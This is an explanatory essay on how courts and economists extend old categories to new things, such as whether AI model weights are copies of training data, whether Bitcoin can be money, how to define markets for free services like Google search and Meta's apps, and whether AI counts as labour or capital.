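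If the law's purpose was to catch thieves who cross state lines, the Court was wrong to exclude aeroplanes, which cross them faster than cars. But criminal law is also meant to tell people beforehand what the state will punish, and for that purpose the Court was right. This also explains how Holmes could favour a broad reading of "copy" for piano rolls, which would have cost Apollo money, but reject a broad reading of "vehicle" for aeroplanes, which would have kept McBoyle in prison.

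### Are a model's weights a copy?

Judges now have to decide whether a generative AI model's finished weights are a "copy" of the texts, images or songs it was trained on, a question that resembles the one about piano rolls. The weights are the numbers that determine the model's output, and training gradually adjusts them. Training also generally involves making ordinary digital copies of the works, but whether that is lawful is a separate question. Verfassungsblog (2025) explained that models do not store texts and images as a hard drive does, but can reproduce some of their training material exactly. Researchers call this memorisation.

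Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, in London. Getty dropped its claim about the model's training at the end of the trial. The University of London's *AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law* (2026) points out that the court therefore never decided whether training on copyright works without a licence infringes copyright. Getty relied instead on a British rule against importing an "article" that is an "infringing copy". An imported article counts as an infringing copy if making it in the United Kingdom would have infringed copyright.

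This rule is easy to understand for pirated books, since anyone who copies them abroad has to import the copies to profit from them in Britain. Getty's lawyers warned that a company could now copy works abroad and import only the results.

In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith (2025) rejected Stability's argument that an "article" must be tangible. When Parliament passed the Act in 1988, every electronic copy was on something tangible, such as a floppy disk. But Parliament had defined copying to include storing a work "in any medium by electronic means", and Smith thought this must cover cloud storage too. She relied on the principle that a statute is "always speaking", which means that judges normally apply it to later developments even if nobody foresaw them. In effect, she treated being tangible as a typical but not necessary feature of articles.

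Smith read "infringing copy" more narrowly. Getty argued that a model was an infringing copy if making it had involved copying. It cited a 2004 case in which a judge ruled that a memory chip was an infringing copy even though it held the copied data for only a fraction of a second. Smith replied that the chip had contained a copy for that long, and had been an infringing copy only while it did. On her reading, an infringing copy must have contained a copy at some time, and Stable Diffusion's weights never had. She could accept that the weights had never contained a copy because Getty had not claimed that they contained any of its pictures, and there was no evidence that the model had memorised one.

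A week later, the Munich Regional Court decided *GEMA v OpenAI* on very different evidence. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, showed that ChatGPT gave large parts of well-known lyrics word for word when given simple requests. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), the court compared these outputs with the lyrics in the training data and ruled out coincidence because the songs were too long and complex. OpenAI replied that its models only reflected patterns learned from the training data as a whole. The judges thought it irrelevant whether this was called storing, copying or reflecting patterns, since the lyrics were "reproducibly contained in the model" and people could perceive them with technical aids. Holmes's mechanical device would also pass this functional test.

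On 31 July 2026, the same court largely upheld GEMA's claim against the AI music generator Suno over the compositions of six songs, including "Rasputin" and "Forever Young". Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026) describes how GEMA's prompts gave the title, lyrics and musical style, so the model had to supply the tune. GEMA repeated each prompt between 4 and 176 times and documented the outputs that most resembled the originals. Choosing the best outputs makes reproduction look more frequent than it is, but it gives little reason to doubt memorisation, because 176 attempts are far too few to arrive at a long melody by chance.

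The judges also compared the model with JPEG and MP3 files, according to *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) in The Freelance, a journalists' union publication. These formats discard some of the original, yet people still regard an MP3 of a song as a copy. The comparison is a good answer to the objection that a model does not contain the exact song. It is weaker evidence that a model resembles an MP3 in other ways, since an MP3, unlike a model, plays the same song every time.

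### Different definitions or different evidence

The Freelance said the Suno decision directly contradicted *Getty*. Taylor Wessing, comparing *Getty* with the OpenAI case, found the courts' approaches similar and attributed the different outcomes to proof. One way to check is to apply each definition to a model that has memorised a work and to one that has not.

| What makes a model a copy of a work | Nobody can recover the work from the model | People can recover the work from the model |
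|---|---|---|
| Making the model involved copying the work unlawfully (Getty's argument) | Copy | Copy |
| The model has at some time contained a copy (Smith) | Not a copy | Depends on whether memorising a work counts as containing it |
| People can perceive the work with technical aids (the Munich court) | Not a copy | Copy |

Taylor Wessing's explanation fits better. Getty's evidence would have given the Munich judges no reason to call Stable Diffusion a copy of its photographs. Smith did not have to decide whether a model that can output a song contains it, and the statutory words she applied, reproducing a work "in any material form", could be read to mean that it does. These cases do not show that the two courts disagree about memorised works, though they may turn out to.

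The real dispute about definition was between Getty and Stability, because under Getty's definition nobody would need to prove memorisation. In *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, Smith (2025) gave Getty permission to appeal and called the definition a pure question of law on which reasonable lawyers may differ. Getty was due to argue the point before the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. The German cases are not final either. Simmons & Simmons reported in August that *GEMA v OpenAI* was under appeal and that Suno could appeal too.

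Even when a definition is settled, the evidence about memorisation needs care. According to Taylor Wessing, the London court accepted that weights of 3.44 gigabytes could not store a training set of about 220 terabytes. The training set was about 64,000 times larger, so the weights cannot hold all of the images, but they could hold some. A model may learn only general patterns from most works and still memorise a few that appeared many times in its training data.

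The reverse mistake would be to conclude from one memorised song that the model is a copy of everything in its training data. In *Kadrey v Meta*, an American case about books, an expert using prompts designed to extract their text could not get more than 50 words and punctuation marks from any of Meta's models. Anyone asking whether weights are a copy therefore has to specify the model and the work.

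A definition of "copy" also has to specify how much effort extracting the work may take. *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, a guest post on the intellectual property blog IPKat, proposes that a copy exists only if people can perceive the work through normal use of the medium. A piano roll would count because it is normally played. Lyrics that a chatbot gives in reply to a simple request would probably count too. A melody that appears once in 176 attempts is a harder case, and the post acknowledges that its proposal does not entirely solve the problem.

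Lind and Holz see AI training as a repeat of the trouble over player pianos, and want Congress and the courts to act before the law falls behind again. The parallel is close for songs the model has memorised, because nobody can read the song in a piano roll or in the model's weights, but a machine can play it from either. It is much weaker when the model has learned from a song only what that song has in common with similar ones, because then nobody can get the song back.

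The Court of Justice of the European Union may not answer the question soon. A Hungarian publisher's claim against Google brought generative AI before the court for the first time. According to the court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), Advocate General Maciej Szpunar advised the judges on 3 November 2026 not to rule on the questions about training, partly because there was no evidence that Google had trained its models on the publisher's articles.

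European legislators had tried to avoid narrow wording. Szpunar (2026) explains in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited* that the right covers direct or indirect, temporary or permanent reproduction "by any means and in any form". This wording would probably have covered a piano roll, but a judge still cannot tell from it whether weights that have memorised nothing are a reproduction at all.

### In defence of reading literally

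Judges who keep to the familiar sense of a word may know that a new machine defeats the purpose of the rule. Day accepted that piano-roll makers might be using composers' music without paying for it, but thought that was a matter for Congress.

One reason for this restraint is that people plan around the law as written. Smith quoted an earlier case for the point that citizens should be able to rely on what they read in an Act of Parliament. Like Apollo, other roll makers had assumed that copyright did not cover their products, and earlier courts had agreed. A broad reading would have made them infringers for doing what judges had repeatedly allowed.

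Legislatures also have more options than courts. Congress could set a price of 2 cents and apply it to future rolls, while a court generally has to decide who wins a dispute over past events.

The purpose of a law can also be hard to identify. Taft and Brandeis disagreed about what the Fourth Amendment was for as much as about what a search was. In *Getty*, copyright law seems to favour Getty if its purpose is to reward authors for their work, but if its purpose is to prevent copying, it doesn't clearly extend to weights that contain no copy. Smith mentioned rewarding authors when she extended "article", and preventing copying when she declined to extend "infringing copy". Both are fair descriptions of copyright law, but a judge who can choose between them has a good deal of freedom.

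Lawmakers may have foreseen a problem even if their law does not mention the machine that now raises it. Justice Hugo Black, dissenting in *Katz*, pointed out that people had listened under windows long before the telephone. He argued that the framers of the Fourth Amendment knew about eavesdropping and could have forbidden it, but they wrote about searching and seizing things.

If courts leave change to legislatures, it may take a long time. Composers and publishers were organised and got a new law within a year, but people whose conversations the police overheard had no comparable lobby. A legislature may also stay silent because it is busy or divided, so its silence is weak evidence of what its members think. Day relied on such silence when he suggested that Congress had accepted the earlier decisions on piano rolls because it had amended copyright law without mentioning them.

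In some cases, courts have no literal reading to apply. Congress had not defined "copy" in the law that Day applied, so he had to choose among the witnesses' definitions, and his choice decided the case. Roll makers could rely on the earlier decisions, but they could not have found the answer in the statute alone.

Lord Wilberforce gave British judges some guidance on when to extend a word, in a passage that Smith also quoted. He said they may do so if the new facts are of the same kind as those the legislature dealt with, or if a clear purpose would otherwise fail. They should be more reluctant if the Act was designed to be restrictive, and much more so if the new thing differs "in kind or dimension" from what the Act was written for. He also said that judges may not fill a gap by guessing what Parliament would have done. His approach still leaves room for judgment, but it requires a judge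 to say what the old and new cases have in common.

### When is a box of parts a weapon?

In *Bondi v VanDerStok* (2025), the United States Supreme Court discussed how words for manufactured things work. Under the Gun Control Act of 1968, firearms dealers must have a licence, check their buyers, and keep records of sales. Congress defined a firearm to include any weapon that fires a projectile by means of an explosive, is designed to do so, or "may readily be converted" to do so. Companies later began selling kits of unfinished parts from which buyers could make guns at home. In 2022, the federal firearms bureau issued a rule treating some of these kits as firearms. The rule's opponents argued that a box of parts is not a weapon.

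Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for seven of the nine justices, upheld the rule against this general challenge. He observed that "weapon" is an artefact noun, a word for something people make, and that such words usually classify things by their intended function. That is why people sometimes use them for unfinished things. An author may ask a friend to comment on a "novel" that is still a draft, and someone may call an IKEA kit a "table" before assembling it.

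These examples show only that "weapon" can apply to a kit. Gorsuch applied it here because of the Act's wording and the facts about the product. The Act expressly included starter guns, which cannot fire a bullet until somebody converts them, so he reasoned that it did not require a weapon to work as sold. One kit could also be finished quickly, since someone who had never seen it before had used common tools to make it into a working pistol in 21 minutes. Gorsuch accepted that other kits might need too much work to count. Justice Clarence Thomas dissented, arguing that Congress had regulated weapons and certain finished parts of them, and that the bureau had no authority to add unfinished ones.

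The 21-minute assembly time matters because of the Act's purpose. If a buyer can have a working gun the same afternoon, selling the kit without a background check defeats that purpose almost as completely as selling a finished gun without one. Selling a block of metal that a skilled machinist could turn into a gun after weeks of work would not have the same effect, even if the seller intended it for that use.

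Intended function gives a less helpful answer for model weights. Developers do not build language models to store song lyrics, and Taylor Wessing notes that Meta trained its models not to recite certain texts. The weights are therefore not a copy of the lyrics if a court goes by intended function, but they may well be if it goes by what users can get out of them. A court that adopts a functional test for copies has to choose between these, and the songwriter's loss depends on what users can get.

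## Features of past cases treated as necessary in defining money and markets

Justice Day ruled that a piano roll was not a copy because people could not read it. He treated a feature of earlier copies as a requirement for later ones. Some economists have reasoned the same way about money, and some judges about markets. People valued silver, salt and tobacco for other uses before they used them as money, and several economists concluded that Bitcoin could not become money because it had no other use. Sellers in earlier markets had nearly always charged their customers, and in 2007 an American judge concluded that web search was not a market because nobody paid for it.

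Unlike Day's ruling, the claim about Bitcoin is a prediction, so we can compare it with what happened.

### The circle that Mises wanted to break

By the end of the nineteenth century, economists explained the price of bread by its marginal utility, meaning how much people want one more loaf given how much they already have. They had trouble explaining the value of money this way. People want money for what it will buy, so their demand for it depends on its purchasing power, which in turn depends on their demand. This makes the explanation circular.

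The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises proposed a way out in *The Theory of Money and Credit* (1912). A farmer who sells a cow for silver has to judge what the silver will buy later, and he judges this from what it bought yesterday. Today's demand for silver therefore depends on yesterday's prices, not today's, and the circle becomes a chain:

demand today ← prices yesterday ← demand yesterday ← prices the day before ← …

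Critics objected that the chain might go back forever. Mises answered that it ends on the last day before anyone accepted silver in order to spend it. On that day people wanted silver only for uses such as ornaments, and marginal utility explains what they would give for it, as it does for bread. Economists call this account the regression theorem.

The other use matters only at the start of the chain. Murray Rothbard, an American follower of Mises, pointed out that if gold lost all its other uses after becoming money, people could keep using it as money because they would still know what it bought the day before. Paper money can survive in the same way. People first accepted dollars as claims on gold, and they kept accepting them after the United States cut the dollar's last link to gold in 1971.

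Mises also drew a general condition from this explanation of how some familiar kinds of money got their value. He wrote that "an object cannot be used as money unless" it already has an exchange value from some other use when people start using it as money. In *Human Action* (1949), he applied the condition to every medium of exchange, which is anything people accept in order to trade it for something else. He defined money as a medium of exchange that people generally accept. He added that nobody could construct even a hypothetical exception to the condition.

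Mises was so confident because of his method, praxeology. He tried to deduce economic laws from the fact that people act to achieve their aims, and he held that observation could not refute such a deduction. His regression theorem therefore gives a reason why a new money must have had an earlier use, rather than only generalising from silver and salt. Without prices from that earlier use, he argued, nobody could judge what the money was worth. People may need some basis for judging what a new money will buy, but it doesn't follow that the basis has to be an earlier use.

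### Deducing that Bitcoin could not become money

Bitcoin, which began in January 2009, is a digital currency that no government or company issues. A bitcoin exists only as an entry in a ledger that thousands of computers maintain together, so nobody can wear it or make anything out of it. This suggested an argument:

- Anything that becomes money must first have had another use.
- Bitcoin had no other use.
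- So Bitcoin cannot become money.

The libertarian writer Stephan Kinsella, who never accepted this argument, keeps a list of people who doubted that Bitcoin could be money. The Spanish economist Jesús Huerta de Soto cited the theorem and put the chances at "null", arguing that money evolves and nobody can create it from nothing. Chris LeRoux published "Why bitcoin can never be money" in 2014. Kinsella notes that a bitcoin cost about $400 when he received the draft and about ten times that three years later. The price rise is weak evidence against LeRoux, since paintings and company shares can also become very expensive without becoming money.

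The early transactions are better evidence. According to Davidson and Block's *Bitcoin, the Regression Theorem, and the Emergence of a New Medium of Exchange* (2015), people began exchanging bitcoins for ordinary currency in 2009. The first dollar exchange rate, published on 5 October that year, was 1,309 bitcoins to the dollar. The website that published it had calculated the rate from the cost of the electricity needed to produce bitcoins. On 22 May 2010, a programmer called Laszlo Hanyecz made the first documented purchase with bitcoins, paying 10,000 for two pizzas. The pizzas cost about $25, or about a quarter of a cent per bitcoin.

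People now trade bitcoins for dollars on exchanges, and investment funds hold them. El Salvador made Bitcoin legal tender in 2021, though it changed the law in 2025 so that businesses no longer had to accept it. Few shops set their prices in bitcoins, and few employers pay wages in them. Most holders seem to treat Bitcoin as an investment.

By Mises's definitions, Bitcoin is a medium of exchange but probably not money. The prediction that it would never become money has not failed, although seventeen years is too short a time to confirm it. Mises's own requirement of an earlier use is more doubtful, because he applied it to every medium of exchange and not only to money. If Bitcoin really had no earlier use, Hanyecz's purchase of pizzas with it was a counterexample.

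### What it costs to save the theorem

Economists who accept the theorem have defended it in several ways. Each defence has some merit but also weakens the theorem's seemingly decisive case against Bitcoin.

Konrad Graf, in *Bitcoins, the regression theorem, and that curious but unthreatening empirical world*, argued that Bitcoin did have a use before it became a medium of exchange. The first people to acquire bitcoins may have wanted them as curiosities, as a code to try to crack, or to show that they belonged to a certain group. Someone who swaps two slices of pizza for a bitcoin just to own one is bartering. Graf thought Hanyecz's deal could have been partly barter, whereas Davidson and Block count it as the first use of Bitcoin as a medium of exchange. Whether it was barter depends on what the person who took the bitcoins meant to do with them, which a record of the transaction does not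 show.

Graf went further and argued that economists do not need to find the earlier use. He reasoned that every medium of exchange had one, and Bitcoin is a medium of exchange, so Bitcoin must have had one. If nobody could find it, they had just not looked in the right way. Graf protects his premise by insisting that the missing property must be there, whereas the philosophy student in Yudkowsky's parable did so by denying that Socrates was a man. But someone could make Graf's argument about anything that people start to use as a medium of exchange, so on this view the theorem can't help us rule out a candidate beforehand.

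Another economist, William Luther, presented this as a dilemma in 2018. If Bitcoin had no use except in exchange, the theorem is false. If the odd tastes of its first owners count as a use, the theorem survives but does little to show which things could become money, since the first owners of almost anything might happen to like it.

Others reply that Bitcoin is still not money. Robert Murphy (2014), in *On Bitcoin and Ludwig von Mises' Regression Theorem*, called it a medium of exchange but not yet a money, and Davidson and Block agreed. This description is reasonable, but it does not justify a condition that Mises applied to all media of exchange. The line between money and other media of exchange is also hard to draw. Graf pointed out that if money had to be the most widely accepted medium of exchange, Mexican pesos would not qualify, because more people accept dollars. Murphy also rejected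 the separate claim that Bitcoin cannot become money.

Davidson and Block's defence is that the theorem covers only money that emerges from barter. In a barter economy there are no money prices, so people can judge what a thing will buy only if others already trade it for its own sake. Where people already use dollars, a new currency can get a dollar price, and people can use that price to work out how much pizza it will buy. Davidson and Block give the example of the Rentenmark, which Germany introduced in 1923 after hyperinflation had ruined the paper mark. Nobody had wanted Rentenmarks for another purpose, but people remembered prices in the old marks and could use those prices as a guide. In Argentina, private clubs issued paper credits that nobody could redeem for pesos, and about 7% of the population traded with them in 2002.

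This defence is better than the others because it follows from Mises's reason for the condition. He thought a new money needed an earlier use because people needed earlier prices. An earlier use was typical of the first moneys, but it was necessary only as long as people had no other way to get prices.

With this restriction, the theorem applies only to an event that is unlikely to happen again, so economists who accept the restriction can't use the theorem against Bitcoin or any other currency launched in a modern economy. The restriction is also hard to reconcile with *Human Action*, where Mises stated the condition without limiting it to barter.

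The appeal to dollar prices also leaves a gap. People can learn from dollar prices what a pizza costs, but not how many bitcoins to expect for a dollar. Davidson and Block treat this as a question of psychology, outside the theorem. Murphy imagined an economist objecting that the first traders had no basis for choosing 10,000 bitcoins for a pizza over 100 or a million, and answered that "they did decide, somehow". The October 2009 rate shows one way to decide, since its calculation started from an electricity bill. According to Davidson and Block, Murphy had also suggested that a person might give up something valuable for a new good only because it could become a medium of exchange. If so, a guess about the future can start the chain of prices, and Mises was wrong to think that only an earlier use could.

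Mises and Rothbard wrote that money had to begin as a commodity, and they generally assumed a tangible one, such as gold. Davidson and Block think this assumption was natural at the time. The intangible goods that Mises and Rothbard knew, such as an hour of someone's labour, did not come in identical units that people could easily pass on. Digital units can be identical, divisible and easy to transfer, and Bitcoin's design limits their supply. Goods with these useful properties had been tangible in the past, but they did not have to be.

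George Pickering offers a more radical defence in his reply to Luther, arguing that Mises was explaining how money gets its purchasing power, not which things could become money. He points out that Mises already accepted another economist's theory of how money originates, and discussed it nearly 100 pages away from the regression theorem. On Pickering's reading, the theorem requires only that some people valued and traded a thing, for whatever reason, before it became a medium of exchange. Rahim Taghizadegan goes further in *The Regression Theorem Explains Bitcoin* and says the theorem "forbids nothing".

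Pickering is probably right about what Mises was mainly trying to do, and the theorem remains a good answer to the problem of the circle. But Mises wrote that an object "cannot" be money without an earlier use, so accepting this defence means dropping one of his conclusions. It also means that nobody should have used the theorem to predict Bitcoin's failure. Taghizadegan admits that his knowledge of Austrian economics helped him explain for years why Bitcoin would probably fail. Even so, he told his readers in 2011 that it could not hurt to acquire a few bitcoins in case they survived.

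Carl Menger's theory of the origin of money, which Mises accepted, gives a better way to make the prediction. Menger, who founded the Austrian school, thought that a thing becomes money when people find it easier to sell than other things. He listed what affects this, including how many people want it and what they can afford, how easily they can divide, store and transport it, and whether governments restrict it. Davidson and Block note that an earlier use can help a new currency by making people more confident that others will accept it, but that confidence can also come from elsewhere. Whether Bitcoin becomes money depends on whether enough people expect others to accept it, and that can change from year to year regardless of what Bitcoin was in 2009.

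### What a 5% price rise can show

American law forbids a company to gain or keep a monopoly by means other than competing on the merits. Before deciding whether a company has a monopoly, judges usually have to define its market by deciding which products compete with its own. A cola maker may look like a monopolist if the market includes only colas, but may have plenty of competition if it includes every soft drink.

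Judges often use the hypothetical monopolist test to define a market. They imagine that one company controls a group of products and ask whether it could profitably raise the price by a small but significant amount, usually 5%, and keep it there. If it could, those products are a market. If too many customers would switch to something else, the judges add the closest alternative to the group and ask again.

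Suppose one company makes all the pencils in a country. The figures here are invented. Each pencil costs 60 cents to make and sells for $1, and the company sells 1,000 a day, so its daily profit is $400. At $1.05, it would earn 45 cents on each pencil and would have to sell 889 to make the same profit. The rise pays only if the company loses fewer than about 11% of its sales. In general, the loss at which a price rise just breaks even is

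L = t / (t + m)

where t is the rise and m is the original profit on each unit, both as shares of the original price. Here that is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.40), or 11%. If a 5% rise would make 20% of pencil buyers switch to pens, pencils alone are not a market.

The test is functional because it depends on what customers do rather than on how much the products resemble each other. In 1964, the Supreme Court put metal cans and glass containers in the same market, despite the products' physical differences, because the businesses that bought them treated them as alternatives.

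But the test works only if customers pay. Google charges nothing for a search, so a 5% increase would leave the price at zero. The formula fails too, because t and m are both shares of the price and we can't divide by zero. Imagining a charge of one cent doesn't help either. Going from free to one cent is not a small percentage increase, and many people might leave because they dislike having to pay. We would learn little from that about whether they would leave if the search results got slightly worse.

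So anyone applying the test to a free product has to change it first, or else conclude that the product has no market.

### KinderStart and free search

KinderStart ran a website that helped parents find information about young children. It said it had about 10 million page views a month by 2005. In March of that year, it disappeared from the results of common Google searches and lost at least 70% of its traffic. It sued Google for monopolising, among other things, a market for search.

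Judge Jeremy Fogel dismissed *KinderStart.com, LLC v. Google, Inc* (2007). He quoted an earlier court's definition of a market as "any grouping of sales" whose sellers would have market power if they acted together. Because KinderStart had not claimed that anyone paid Google to search, he concluded that search was not a market under competition law. He added that KinderStart had cited no authority for applying that law to free services.

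Fogel's ruling took account of how Google made its money. KinderStart had alleged that at least 98% of Google's revenue came from advertising connected with search, and Fogel acknowledged that free search could bring in revenue from other sources. He rejected a separate market for search advertising as too narrow because companies could advertise elsewhere on the internet. He also found that KinderStart had not properly alleged other parts of its claim, so it would have lost even if he had accepted its market. Eric Goldman (2007), in *KinderStart v. Google Dismissed*, saw a little sympathy in the ruling because Fogel wrote that KinderStart might be able to allege a dangerous probability of monopoly if it could identify a market.

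Defining a market as a "grouping of sales" caused no problems when the people who used a product also paid for it, because competing for users meant competing for sales. But Google competed with Yahoo for users without selling them anything, and it earned more from advertisers when it had more users.

Eleven weeks later, another federal judge in California took a different approach to another free website. In *LiveUniverse, Inc. v. MySpace, Inc.* (2007), Judge Howard Matz had to decide whether social networking sites could be a market on their own or whether it had to include dating sites. He asked where MySpace's members would go if it closed, a question that doesn't depend on whether they pay. He thought they would set up profiles on another social network, not a dating site, so he accepted a market without dating sites. MySpace won anyway, because Matz found that the conduct LiveUniverse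 complained of was not unlawful.

The law professor John Newman criticised KinderStart in *Antitrust in Zero-Price Markets* (2015). He argued that people who use free services still give something in return, mainly their attention and personal information. A company with little competition can demand more of both, for example by showing more advertisements, so users can be worse off even though the price stays at zero. Newman's argument does not depend on whether attention is a price in the ordinary sense. Competition law is meant to protect customers from companies that can treat them worse because they have nowhere else to go, and a company can do that without charging them.

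In *United States of America et al. v. Google LLC* (2024), a court found that Google had a monopoly in search, a service Fogel had not recognised as a market. The federal government and a group of states had sued Google for paying companies such as Apple to make it the default search engine. Judge Amit Mehta had to decide whether general search engines, which cover the whole web, formed a market. Google said that it also competed with sites such as Amazon, where people search for particular kinds of things, but Mehta did not think these were adequate substitutes. He ruled on 5 August 2024 that Google had unlawfully maintained monopolies in general search services and in the text advertisements that appear with search results, according to Jenner & Block's *Key Takeaways from United States v. Google*.

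Google handled nearly 90% of general searches in the United States in 2020. Mehta also relied on a Google study from that year, which indicated that the company could make its search results significantly worse without losing search revenue. This is close to what the 5% test is meant to find out. A company facing strong competition would expect to lose users and advertising revenue if it did that.

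The finding is under appeal. MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) reported in October that Google argued it had only competed on the merits. Google was defending its conduct, not returning to the idea that free search has no market. According to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*, both sides asked for a hearing as early as 9 December.

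### A market drawn around friends' posts

By the time the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) took Meta to trial in 2025, nobody disputed that free apps could have a market. The FTC, which enforces US competition law, accused Meta of protecting a monopoly by buying Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. It said that Facebook and Instagram belonged to a market for "personal social networking", meaning apps that people use to keep up with friends and family, and that the only other apps in this market were Snapchat and a small app called MeWe. It argued that TikTok and YouTube were outside this market because they were for entertainment.

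Judge James Boasberg rejected this market in *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025). Posts from friends had once made up most of what people saw on Facebook and Instagram. By January 2025, content from friends took up only 17% of Americans' time on Facebook and 7% of their time on Instagram. They spent most of the rest watching short videos by strangers, which an algorithm chose for them. Boasberg found these videos indistinguishable from those on TikTok and YouTube.

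Those percentages show how people used the apps, not what they would do if the apps got worse. Someone might spend only 7% of their time on friends' posts and still stay on Instagram because of them. Boasberg accepted that what mattered was how people would respond if the apps got worse. He adapted the 5% test to free apps by asking whether a company that controlled both Facebook and Instagram would maximise its profit by making them about 5% worse than they would be with competition, for example by adding advertisements.

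Nobody had measured this directly, so he turned to other evidence of where people went. He gave most weight to an experiment by John List, an economist Meta had hired as an expert witness. List recruited 6,000 people and tracked how long they spent on each app on their phones. After four weeks, he randomly chose some of them to receive $4 for each hour they cut from their use of Facebook or Instagram. The others got a fixed weekly payment. Over the next four weeks, the people paid to cut back reduced their use of the app by about two-thirds.

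Many of them went to YouTube, but people spend a lot of time on YouTube anyway. To allow for this, List divided the share of the freed time that went to each app by the share of time people had spent on it before the payments began. A ratio of 1 means people spent the freed time as they usually would. A higher ratio suggests that the app is a substitute.

| App that people used instead | Paid to use Facebook less | Paid to use Instagram less |
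|---|---|---|
| Facebook | – | 2.4 |
| Instagram | 4.0 | – |
| TikTok | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| YouTube | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Snapchat | 1.9 | 2.1 |

The FTC had included Snapchat in the market and left out TikTok and YouTube, but Snapchat had a lower ratio than either. The differences between YouTube and Snapchat are fairly small, so the table is better evidence that all these apps are substitutes than that YouTube is a closer substitute than Snapchat.

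Sudden interruptions gave similar results. When Meta's apps went offline for several hours in October 2021, TikTok gained the most use and YouTube came second. Snapchat gained less than a third as much as TikTok. Meta had only recently introduced its own short videos, so many users were probably missing their friends' posts, yet they turned to TikTok more than to Snapchat.

The FTC's categories also implied that people who could not open TikTok would go mostly to YouTube, because both were for entertainment, while Facebook and Instagram were for keeping up with friends. TikTok went offline in the United States for about half a day in January 2025, just before a ban was due to take effect. During the outage, its users spent the largest share of their free time on Facebook, followed by Instagram and then YouTube. Compared with earlier weekends, Americans spent 58% or 72% more time on Instagram,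 depending on the measurement, and 10% or 12% more on Facebook.

India's ban on TikTok in 2020 lasted much longer than an outage of a few hours, which might reveal only what people do while they wait. List compared India with an average of other countries, weighted to match India's use of Meta's apps before the ban. After nine months, Indians' time on Facebook had grown by more than 60%, but the comparison group's had not changed. Time on Instagram was up by 150% in India and by about 25% in the comparison group, so the ban seems to have roughly doubled Indians' time on the app.

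### From a ban to a 5% change

Boasberg acknowledged that none of this was the 5% test. A ban removes an app, and India is a different market from the United States. The two-thirds fall in use shows that even $4 an hour is a strong incentive. People who would leave Instagram for that much money might not leave because of a few more advertisements.

The TikTok interruptions are also limited as evidence because they show that people without TikTok turn to Instagram, while the legal question is whether people would leave Instagram for TikTok if Instagram got worse. The effects of TikTok's arrival are more direct evidence. Meta estimated in 2021 that TikTok had reduced the time its new users spent on Facebook by 17 to 26%. Boasberg also noted that Meta spent about $4 billion in 2024 on Reels, the short-video feature it had introduced to compete with TikTok. Meta would probably have had little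 reason to spend so much if its users had nowhere else to go.

The FTC objected that people may switch only because a monopolist has already made its product too expensive. If a monopolist has raised its price as far as it profitably can, any further rise will drive customers away, and a judge may mistake this for healthy competition. Lawyers call this mistake the Cellophane fallacy, after a 1956 case in which the Supreme Court found that cellophane competed with other wrapping materials. Applied to Meta, the objection is that people might turn to TikTok only because Facebook already shows too many advertisements.

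Boasberg was not very worried by this. He reasoned that the fallacy would not change which alternative apps people liked best. It also would not explain why people moved to Meta's apps when TikTok was unavailable, since apps that were already worse than they should be would attract fewer people. These are good arguments that the apps compete, but they are less conclusive about whether the competition is strong enough to stop Meta from making its apps 5% worse, and Boasberg had to use his judgment to conclude that it was.

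It isn't clear how to measure a 5% increase for a free app. A monopolist can raise the price of a pencil from $1 to $1.05, but nobody knows how many extra advertisements make Facebook 5% worse. When Facebook showed no advertisements to a small group of users, they spent only 7% more time on it. This could mean people hardly mind advertisements, or that they mind them but have no better app. Facebook's subscription in Europe helps separate these explanations because it lets people avoid the advertisements without leaving. It costs €5.99 a month on the web, and fewer than 0.01% of users have bought it. This suggests most people don't mind the advertisements very much, though some may refuse to pay for an app they are used to getting free.

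The FTC had no measurements of its own to set against Meta's, and Boasberg wrote that it offered "no empirical evidence of substitution whatsoever". It relied more on how the apps differed. Neither side's expert was neutral. Before the FTC hired its main economic expert, he had urged the government to bring the case, and List was working for Meta. But List's main finding was consistent with the evidence from the outages and with what Meta had told its own managers before the trial.

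Boasberg ruled on 18 November 2025, and the FTC announced its appeal two months later (Associated Press, 2026). In October 2026, the FTC was still asking the appeals court to revive the case (MediaPost, *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta*, 2026).

Boasberg accepted that the FTC's category, personal social networking, may have been a market of its own in 2012 and 2014, when Facebook bought Instagram and WhatsApp, and even in 2020, when the FTC sued. But he held that the law the FTC sued under required it to prove a current or imminent violation. His ruling that Meta had no monopoly in 2025 therefore leaves open whether Facebook had one when it bought Instagram.

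## Labour and capital when software can do the work

Economists divide most of what a business uses into labour and capital. Labour is the work people do, and capital is the equipment, buildings and software people have made for use in production. Every worker and machine used to fit clearly into one category or the other.

Economists infer much more about labour and capital than the definitions contain. Capital has an owner, who can get more of it by investing. Extra capital has usually made workers more productive, which tends to raise their wages. Workers can learn a new job when an old one disappears, but their number grows slowly because it takes about twenty years to raise and educate a worker. These inferences were safe while only people could learn new jobs and nobody could manufacture people.

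Advanced AI could have features of both labour and capital. A company can own an AI system and pay for more copies of it, as it can with looms. But unlike a loom, a sufficiently capable AI system could learn bookkeeping this year and move next year to a job that doesn't exist yet, as a worker could. As with money and markets, features that have always occurred together may stop doing so.

### How the label changes a forecast

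Economics students learn to relate a country's output Y to its capital K and labour L with a formula such as

Y = K^(1/3) · L^(2/3)

If competition makes firms pay for each input according to what a little more of it would add to output, capital receives a third of all income and labour two-thirds. Economists long observed roughly this split in rich countries.

Suppose K and L both start at 1, so Y is 1 too. The country then installs enough AI to double either capital or labour, depending on which a forecaster counts it as. The wage is what an hour of work adds to output, (2/3) · (K/L)^(1/3). The table's figures for AI as labour are based on the assumptions that the AI does as much work as all the country's people and that employers don't care which they hire.

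| How the forecaster counts AI | Output | Wages | People's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| As capital | × 1.26 | up 26% | 67% |
| As labour | × 1.59 | down 21% | 33% |
| As enough of each to double both | × 2 | unchanged | 33% |

The two forecasters disagree about whether pay will rise or fall, but each got the answer from labelling AI "labour" or "capital", without having looked at an AI system.

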